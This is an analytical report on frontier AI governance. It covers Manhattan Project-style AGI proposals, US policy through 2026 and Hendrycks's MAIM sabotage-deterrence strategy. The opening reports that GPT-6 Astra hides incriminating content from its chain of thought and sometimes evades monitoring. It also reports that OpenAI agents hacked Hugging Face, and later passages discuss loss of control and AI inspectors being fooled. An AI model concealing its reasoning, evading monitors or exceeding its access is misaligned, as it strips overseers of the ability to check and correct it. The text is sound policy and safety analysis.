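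OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that its concern about evasion rests largely on tests of that kind, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the company's standard evaluations also found a decline in monitorability, according to system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decline "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. Astra may well be better aligned than Sol, but a lack of visible misbehaviour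 is weaker evidence of good behaviour in a model that reveals less about its reasoning. The risk is also real, since OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face in July.

This trend would directly harm automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating partly by reading their agents' chains of thought. If the agents had revealed less, the researchers would have had less reason to trust the 2.4% figure and the claim that none of the winning methods involved cheating.

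Astra's design is also a worry because it reportedly uses looped Transformers, which let a model repeat internal computations without writing anything down. This resembles the change Aschenbrenner predicted for the end of an intelligence explosion, but it has come sooner. Several safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that it would lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that others might do this even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

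A lead over China wouldn't solve this by itself, because American companies also compete with one another. A company that kept its models legible could lose ground to a domestic rival that didn't. Aschenbrenner expects the leading American laboratories to merge into a single government project, which would at least remove that source of pressure.

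## A Manhattan Project for AGI: the recommendation and what Washington did

Aschenbrenner calls this government programme the Project, and a version of it has had supporters in Washington since 2024. The best-known proposal came that November, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress has not set one up. The Trump administration describes AI development as a race and often compares it to the building of the bomb, but it has left private companies to build and own the most capable AI.

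### What the Commission asked for

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China and recommend legislation, according to the USCC's page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission can't make policy. All 12 members approved the 2024 report, which followed six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses. Their next recommendation after the AGI programme was to end the duty-free treatment of online purchases worth less than $800.

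In the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), the commissioners asked Congress for two specific measures:

- Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for American defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others, so a data centre with this rating could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of commercial customers.

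The Commission gave no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes. Its recommendation also left open who would run the programme, how the companies would protect their secrets and what would happen if the AI turned out to be unsafe.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that he expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, but that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there would be risks to confront along the way. His answer addresses who should own AGI, but not what to do about a system that neither government could control.

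The recommendation came five months after *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison. He could have influenced the Commission, but the shared comparison is weak evidence that he did, and the recommendation doesn't mention him. Kuiken told Axios only that he had suggested the idea to his fellow commissioners.

### The evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the Commission published its full 793-page report, a freelance journalist searched it for support for this claim. He wrote in the Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

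The Commission did have evidence about Chinese AI in general. In its summary, it described rapid progress, substantial investment and military work on autonomous vehicles, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". It judged that the United States led in total computing power and AI models, that America and its partners led in advanced chips, and that the United States and China each had some advantages in data. This is a good reason to worry about Chinese military AI, but a country can build better drones without trying to build AGI. The American lead also makes an emergency programme look less necessary, although it wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks a few months could decide the outcome.

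The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. But Kuiken gave Axios a different reason for the recommendation. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that it was further ahead than they had thought. This was a precautionary argument that the United States should act before it had proof, because it might not notice a Chinese breakthrough in time. Another of the Commission's ten main recommendations asked for a classified assessment of how well the intelligence agencies could detect Chinese preparations for a conflict.

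Precaution makes sense when preparing for a threat does little harm. Here it could do great harm, because an American announcement might persuade China to start a race. It is also unclear what could count against the argument, since a lack of evidence could always mean that China was hiding something. The Obsolete Newsletter compares it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later revealed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. That mistake doesn't show that the warnings about China are false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before starting a crash programme.

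The newsletter also lists mistakes in the report, such as references to a non-existent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. Seth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. That seems right, but the mistakes are a reason for more caution about the Commission's technical judgements. The Commission's definition of AGI is a bigger problem. It seems to include systems "as good as" humans but also requires them to surpass the best humans, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded.

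Seth agreed with the newsletter's main complaint. He doubted that China was racing at the time, and thought its beliefs about American intentions would partly determine whether it started. The newsletter's author replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing evidence that China wasn't racing. That inference is too strong, given the classified annex and Kuiken's explanation, which suggests that the Commission didn't think it needed such evidence.

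### From the memorandum to the Genesis Mission

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, a few weeks before the Commission published its report. The report was current only to 11 October, so it couldn't take the final memorandum into account. Biden told federal agencies to use advanced AI for national security, to help American developers protect their work from foreign spies and to make it easier to build data centres. He also made the US AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. His plan was to use and protect private companies' AI, and he didn't propose that the government build AGI itself.

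On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump stood at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The spending was on the scale of a national project, but the money was private. The president's support helped the companies politically but did not give the government control of the models they would train.

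The administration soon began to use the Commission's comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. The plan promised less regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also recommended high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and government evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks. Unlike the leaders of a secret weapons programme, however, the administration also wanted companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

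The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that officials have most directly compared with the Manhattan Project. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to connect AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. It is officially described as comparable to the wartime project in urgency and ambition, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US Officially Launches the Genesis Mission", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

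The mission is meant to speed up science. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as fusion, new materials, quantum computing and particle physics. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The teams will get access to AI models, software for building AI agents and the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department hopes that AI will help them read the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment, and that this will double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

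The largest award described by Huxiu gives Idaho National Laboratory $60 million over three years for Prometheus, which aims to use AI to design, build and run nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Most of the other teams begin with a nine-month stage, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of them to reach the next one. Some scientists worry that this will favour quick demonstrations over basic research.

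None of this amounts to an AGI programme. Genesis could help the United States in a race indirectly, for example through better materials for chips or cheaper electricity. But its stated goal is better science, and the projects don't include training a more capable general-purpose model. Its budget is also small by frontier AI standards. The White House has announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, about 1% of what Stargate's backers planned to spend. Partners have promised the Department of Energy another $800 million or more, including cloud computing and engineering help from Microsoft and access to IBM's quantum computers.

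### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has also relied on companies to manage the risks. A 2026 order on pre-release government review of new models left participation voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. Trump had rejected calls for new regulation, preferring this approach and staying ahead of China, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

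Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

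The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On the day of the accord, he also signed an order telling federal agencies to use his term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *The Task Force Is Real*, a newsletter from The White Rabbit Report (2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include ordinary prediction software. Trump's promise that America will lead the world in Super Intelligence therefore doesn't commit him to building superintelligence in the usual sense, although he hasn't ruled it out.

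The Force won't function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will examine how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. Its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, so it could become more important. The White House can extend the Force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency.

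Clayton's reasoning resembles the case for racing. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers, especially those from adversaries. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump making the same point more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the United States can use some of it for alignment work. At the meeting with executives on 29 September, Trump said of America's lead only that "we're going to keep our lead". A lead gives no extra time for safety if the government is never willing to give up any of it.

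The administration doesn't agree with Aschenbrenner about the danger either. In an interview published on 3 October, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and said that people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. Aschenbrenner wants the state to take over because he thinks the danger is too great for private companies, so someone who considers the warnings exaggerated can support a race with China and see no need for the Project.

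On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, under a memo dated 13 October. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that misuse AI. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the announcement that American innovators would continue to power development, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Protecting private AI companies from foreign spies could become part of a government AGI programme, but it would be just as useful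 without one.

### How much of the Project exists

Aschenbrenner's Project would put the merged laboratories under one chain of command, with state funding, military-grade security and an alliance of democracies behind them. The table compares these elements with the measures in place by early November 2026.

| Element | Status | What Washington has done |
|---|---|---|
| Merged laboratories | Absent | The leading companies remain separate and compete with one another. |
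| State funding of frontier training | Absent | Private investors pay for Stargate. Federal money for the Genesis Mission goes to scientific projects. |
| Military-grade security | Partly adopted | The government has planned secure data centres for its own use and made foreign theft and misuse of AI a priority. It has not imposed military security on the companies' laboratories. |
| One chain of command | Absent | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy but doesn't direct the development of any model. |
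| Alliance | Partly adopted | The United States promotes exports of its AI to allies. They have no joint AGI programme. |

The two entries marked partial are generous. Governments protected valuable technology and sold it to allies long before anyone proposed an AGI project, so neither policy is good evidence that officials followed Aschenbrenner or the Commission. The Manhattan Project comparison is also weak evidence. Wright and the White House used it after the Commission did, but they applied it to private investment and faster science, whereas the Commission had asked for a programme to acquire AGI.

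A government AGI project could leave the companies formally private. Aschenbrenner allowed for a joint venture or defence contracts, and Kuiken also had contracts in mind. A better test than ownership is whether the government sets the goal, pays for the training and decides what happens to the finished model. By that test the United States has no AGI project, although its government supports the companies that are trying to build AGI.

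Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, because he expected the government to take over in about 2027 or 2028, after AI had become impressive enough to alarm Washington. The president now gives AI a great deal of attention, which supports the forecast in one respect, but officials have so far responded by asking companies to police themselves. American policy in 2026 is closer to a private race with government encouragement than to the government project he predicted.

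### Does the comparison fit?

The Columbia University historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison in an October 2026 essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, titled (in translation) *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"*. He argues that the White House invokes the bomb to create urgency and drama, but also some reassurance, and that this gives a sanitised picture of the danger. He finds it unprecedented that something with such large geopolitical effects came from the private sector, and from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

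This is a strong objection to describing current policy as a Manhattan Project. The wartime scientists worked for a government that had decided what it wanted and would own the result. The companies that signed the accord have customers, investors and rivals, and the government has no comparable authority over them. The objection is weaker against the Commission's proposal, because Kuiken or Aschenbrenner could answer that the government should step in because AI originated in the private sector.

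Rebecca Gibbons, writing for the national-security site War on the Rocks, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She wants policymakers to look more closely at command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project framing itself. Her first example is the president's sole authority to launch American nuclear weapons. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could affect millions of people. But a nuclear launch kills directly, while the harm from a publicly released AI model may come later, when other people use it to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

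The government can guard a small number of warheads and control who may order their use. AI models, however, can be released to the public, and controlling a widely available model means dealing with everyone who can use it. Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful for drawing attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to address the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a programme whose main purpose is to build AGI first.

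The comparison is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Kuiken pointed out to Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also relied on contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. Relying on private companies therefore doesn't make a government AGI programme impossible, provided that the government gives the orders. Some of the institutions are also the same. Oak Ridge, which the government built to produce material for the bomb, now leads nine Genesis projects and takes part in 32.

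Seth pointed out that the United States won the race for nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union soon built its own with the help of stolen secrets. The American monopoly lasted four years. Anyone who expects a lead in AGI to last should therefore care a great deal about security, and should doubt that even good security would be enough. Washington has only partly adopted security measures.

The wartime Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. That fear was reasonable at the time, and acting on it without proof may have been the right decision. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. But the American government had already spent the money and built the factories, and the finding was not enough to make it stop. It used the bomb against Japan the following August.

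## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threatened sabotage

China could probably do a lot of damage to an American project to build superintelligence, whereas neither Germany nor Japan could have stopped the Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, first posted on 7 March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would sabotage such a project. They want the great powers to openly accept that each can wreck the others' most dangerous AI projects, so that nobody starts one.

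Hendrycks explained the timing in an interview for the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He thought China had almost caught up since 2024, when the idea of an American AGI project became popular, so the United States could no longer count on a large lead. He also expected a sudden advance to alarm governments at some point, and wanted them to have a better plan ready.

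### A threat either way

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the premise that a state's superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not the state kept control of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that those rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage.

This argument is unusual because it doesn't depend much on how hard alignment is, whereas racing looks better if alignment is easy and halting looks better if it is hard. Governments need only believe that superintelligence is possible. A Chinese official who expected the Americans to control their superintelligence perfectly would have as much reason to worry as one who expected them to lose control of it. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's forum post about the paper, considered this a big advantage.

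The dilemma leaves out the chance that a country would control a superintelligence and treat everyone else well. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. That seems right about Russia and China, but it is less convincing about Britain or Japan, which have relied on American nuclear weapons for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to fear a loss of control, but an ally that trusted the United States would have little else to fear, so for allies the argument does depend on how hard alignment is.

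Rivals fear a controlled superintelligence mainly because it might let its owner defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks concedes in his forum post that this would be hard to do. He and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about one country inventing and deploying new weapons much faster than everyone else.

Only some dangerous AI abilities would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier that superpowers have little use for biological weapons and share an interest in keeping them from terrorists, so they have a reason to cooperate over AI that is expert in virology. AI that could find nuclear submarines would give them a much stronger reason to attack.

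### The recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja consider an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, the most plausible way for one country to get that far ahead. They accept that the United States and China are probably only months apart. But a country that started a recursion first might turn those months into a lead its rival could never overcome.

Hendrycks told Frazier that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers. The 10,000 copies in the paper's example, working at 100 times human pace, would do 5,000 times as much work as those researchers if research required only thinking. But AI research also requires experiments, and the copies would have to share a limited number of chips with those experiments. The speed-up would therefore be less than 5,000-fold, which makes the paper's more modest case, a tenfold speed-up, easier to believe.

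Even a tenfold speed-up would make supervision very difficult. The copies would design their successors, which would do the next round of research. During a safety review that took people one month, the AIs would make as much progress as ten months of research makes today. The developer could pause the research during the review, but would give up much of the speed that made the recursion attractive.

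This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "the default" in a full-speed recursion. Hendrycks told Frazier that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of the process, which is a weaker claim than that they probably would. He put the overall chance of AI turning out catastrophically at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier.

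A government might start a recursion despite these odds. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists leading the project, set the limit for this risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that governments in an AI race would tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, because they would consider defeat by a rival just as unacceptable.

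### The strategies they reject

Superintelligence Strategy rejects the view that almost nothing should restrain AI, mainly because terrorists could use the same models and chips as everyone else. People who hold this view don't want the government to require tests for dangerous abilities, restrict chip exports or discourage companies from releasing their models openly. Hendrycks, a co-author, also thinks that attackers have the advantage over defenders in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so spreading hacking abilities widely would do more harm than good. He told Frazier that restraint needn't burden companies much at present, because he estimates that they can test a chatbot for dangerous uses in about a week before release.

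The paper criticizes voluntary moratoriums, in which the major powers stop either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability such as expert hacking. Armed forces want many of those abilities, so a test result meant to trigger a halt could instead convince them that the project is working. Without inspections, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. Both objections are much weaker against a verified halt such as the one in the MIRI treaty.

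Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this distinction. They write that wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and block violations. They expect deterrence to come first and make such agreements possible.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against a US monopoly project partly because it would be hard to hide. Hendrycks told Frazier that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. China would then have a target and a strong motive to attack it. The US-China Commission's recommendation therefore seems self-defeating to Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect China to intervene before the United States could finish the project.

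The government would also struggle to protect the project from spies. In his forum post, Hendrycks points out that many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. A government that excluded them could lose much of the talent it needed. Protecting the project's secrets and buildings against a superpower would also divert time and money from AI development.

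Aschenbrenner wants this sort of security because an American lead is worth little if China can steal the results. Hendrycks doubts the government could achieve it quickly, and thinks achieving it would make the situation less stable because China might assume the worst about a project it could no longer observe.

The argument about China's reaction applies to private companies too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so one might begin without any government programme. China would have little reason to care whether a company or the Pentagon owned the data centre. Washington therefore doesn't remove the danger of sabotage by leaving frontier AI to the private sector, although a company selling chatbots may look less threatening than a government that has announced a bid for supremacy.

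### What states would threaten

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly serious actions that states could threaten under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM):

- Espionage would tell a state what its rival was building and how close it was to finishing.
- In covert sabotage, hackers or insiders would quietly spoil the rival's work, so that the finished AI was disappointing.
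- An open cyberattack would disrupt a data centre or its power supply, and the rival would know that someone had attacked it.
- A physical attack would destroy the data centre. The authors think that this would probably be unnecessary.
- In an extreme case, a state might threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default regime on the grounds that these options already exist and states don't need a treaty to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix some of these weaknesses, but would fall behind in AI while it did.

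One reader of Hendrycks's forum post summarised the strategic logic as three situations. If the United States or China bids for dominance, a cyberwar destroys both countries' AI infrastructure. If both agree to stop, either can break the agreement at any time. In the third situation, which the reader considered stable, each country could destroy the other's AI projects but doesn't, because neither is bidding for dominance.

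The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited, and Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD. MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because a government may not want to spend a fortune on a project that someone is likely to ruin. Several critics doubt that MAIM's threats would be credible, but its proponents' proposals mostly address what could go wrong if they were.

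### Keeping the threats under control

Sabotage could be very dangerous if states resorted to it whenever they felt threatened. A government might attack too early because its spies had overestimated a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. They want to replace this "default regime of unstructured preemption" with something more predictable.

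Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to declare an escalation ladder, a shared understanding of which actions are more serious and what might follow if a project continues. Otherwise, a government that found hackers in a data centre might mistake a limited warning for the start of a war. The ladder would also let a state object to a project through small disruptions before considering anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that ignored these warnings and fortified its data centres would show it was serious about dominance.

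Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that the threshold for an attack has to be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested that threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They prefer a threshold based on recursion, and say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation without human involvement.

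*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to the nuclear idea of city avoidance, in which each side aims at military bases instead of the other's population. Distance would protect people from a missile, and it would also help in a cyberattack. If a data centre shares a power station with a city, an attacker can't cut power to one without the other. Hendrycks considers disabling the power supply much less escalatory than bombing the data centre, so it makes sense to separate the two supplies in advance.

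Superintelligence Strategy asks governments to leave remote data centres, some of their most valuable property, easy to attack for the sake of stability. MAIM requires states not to make their AI projects invulnerable, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile shields. A state that buried its data centres might be protecting ordinary business from terrorists, but its rivals would have trouble distinguishing this from preparation for a recursion.

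Transparency would help states avoid attacking the wrong target. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions may look much like one used to run a recursion. Hendrycks points to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory and photograph military sites. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of AI projects.

He also suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An AI would examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules, potentially with a single yes or no. The other country could then check compliance without learning the developer's secrets. However, both countries would have to trust the inspecting AI, and the case for deterrence assumes that very capable AI systems may not be trustworthy. A simple, well-understood inspector would be safer,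 but a much more capable AI might be able to fool it more easily.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Superintelligence Strategy, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, predicts that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and describes this as the default. It also recommends escalation ladders, remote data centres and inspections, none of which would happen automatically. It denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

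The denial is fair but incomplete. Hendrycks told Frazier that it would make sense for the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI programmes and to develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them. He wants these preparations to make the deterrent more credible and physical strikes unnecessary. A threat deters only if others believe it, so a government that followed his advice would have to be willing to attack, even if it hoped never to.

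In his forum post, Hendrycks writes that states "may preventively sabotage" rival projects, but in the revised paper, he and his co-authors write that states "may threaten to sabotage" them. If deterrence worked, states would often threaten sabotage but rarely carry it out, so the paper's wording fits the strategy better.

The forecast is weaker as a description of the present. In his interview with Frazier, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and didn't claim that China was already thinking this way. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited the journalist Robert Wright's point that the rational time to sabotage American AI had already come, and asked why nobody seemed to be doing it. China may expect to steal what it needs, as the commenter suggested, or may not believe superintelligence is close. Neither explanation refutes the strategy, but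 "Superintelligence Strategy" seems to use "default" to mean what states can be expected to do once they take superintelligence seriously.

Another reader of the forum post complained that the authors, like Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness*, presented what they wanted to happen as inevitable and risked creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is reasonable, but the authors could reply that deterrence requires such a prophecy because it works only if governments expect their rivals to respond. Persuading officials in Washington and Beijing to expect sabotage is therefore part of the strategy. Hendrycks told Frazier that spreading the idea among policymakers was the main task.

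He and Schmidt were more direct when they addressed the public. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they presented MAIM as a strategy that could help the United States, alongside nonproliferation and investment in American industry. A statement on the Center for AI Safety's advocacy site describes the paper's contents as recommendations that policymakers must put into action.

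### Terrorists and ordinary competition

Deterrence can't restrain terrorists, who have no data centres to lose and some of whom don't care whether they survive. The second part of the strategy is therefore nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, much as they do with nuclear material. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Companies that make DNA to order already have a similar safeguard, which is to screen orders for known pathogens.

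Hendrycks argued that the superpowers could cooperate on this even while threatening each other, since the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its nuclear material. Frazier suggested that China might let militants have advanced AI to draw the United States into a war in the Middle East. Hendrycks thought this unlikely, partly because it would be hard to give militants useful abilities without also giving them dangerous ones.

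Hendrycks emphasizes stopping terrorists from stealing models more than stopping superpowers. This lower standard of security is much cheaper and more achievable, and it also suits MAIM, which works better when rivals can see one another's projects. But it would let a capable intelligence service steal a model and perhaps begin its own intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to deal with that.

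The third part is competitiveness. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that countries adopt AI in their armed forces, write laws for AI agents and limit the political disruption from automation. It especially recommends that the United States make more of its own AI chips, because the country depends on Taiwan for them. Hendrycks told Frazier that many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan this decade at 20% or more, and that China spends about $50 billion a year on its semiconductor industry. He would let countries compete over chips, robots and drones as hard as they like, as long as they don't compete to build superintelligence first.

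Hendrycks and Khoja count fragile chip supplies among the reasons states can stop one another's AI projects. An American chip industry that could survive the loss of Taiwan would remove part of that vulnerability and so weaken deterrence. The data centres would still be exposed to sabotage, so the strategy could still work, but a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether new American factories were meant for economic security or for a race.

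### What they would allow later

A diagram in "Superintelligence Strategy" places MAIM between "accelerate" and "Pause AI". In the near term, the paper would let companies keep training and selling better models, and armed forces keep adopting them. It mainly objects to a recursion or another bid for dominance. It calls a project to attempt a recursion "currently ill-advised", which leaves open attempting one later.

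*Superintelligence Strategy* returns to that possibility in its conclusion. It suggests that if economies grow and tension between the great powers eases, a slow recursion could go ahead and eventually produce superintelligence. Several countries would have to supervise it, the participants would have to accept only a low risk, and governments would have to negotiate how to share the benefits. The paper adds in its answers to common questions that any attempt should take place in a controlled environment after extensive preparation, without intense competition pushing people to take risks. Hendrycks told Frazier that an attempt on such terms would come "much later on".

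Superintelligence Strategy permits a jointly supervised recursion but doesn't specify how slow it would have to be, which countries would supervise it or how much risk would count as low. Compton's limit of three in a million would be an obvious candidate for the risk limit, but AI researchers couldn't show that even a slow recursion met it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could use known physics to estimate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, whereas AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control. Governments would have to accept a much looser standard or wait for a much better science of alignment.

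Superintelligence Strategy also leaves unclear who would give permission. It doesn't propose a body like the Executive Council in the MIRI treaty. Under MAIM alone, a recursion could proceed if every state able to sabotage it chose not to. China and the United States would each have something close to a veto, and Russia might have one too. Most other countries would have no say, although a loss of control would endanger them just as much.

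Hendrycks and Khoja later described the purpose of MAIM as holding off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They expect states to begin with spies and hackers and gradually add inspections, because rivals would rather see into one another's projects than race without knowing what the others are doing. A joint recursion would require much more trust, because governments that had spent years preparing to sabotage each other's AI would have to supervise the world's most powerful system together and agree on when to stop it.

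## Would the threat of sabotage work, and would it amount to a halt?

A government will give up a superintelligence project for fear of sabotage only if it expects its rivals to act and expects the damage to matter. Several analysts who take the danger of superintelligence seriously doubt that it would. David Abecassis, one of the authors of the MIRI treaty, checked the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and concluded that it was unlikely to be effective or stable. His objections and those of other critics mostly concern five requirements:

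- A visible red line. Both sides know what would provoke sabotage, and nobody can reach superintelligence without doing it.
- Timely detection. A rival notices that someone has crossed the line while it can still intervene.
- Effective sabotage. An attack stops the project, or does enough harm to make it not worth attempting.
- A believable will to act. The builder expects its rival to attack despite the risk of retaliation.
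- Assurance. A state that holds back can expect to be safe, both from attack and from a rival that builds superintelligence anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered many of the critics in September 2025, and they defend some of these points much better than others.

### The red line

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an April 2025 essay by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch was during the Cold War. They expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, and China might never find the right moment to object.

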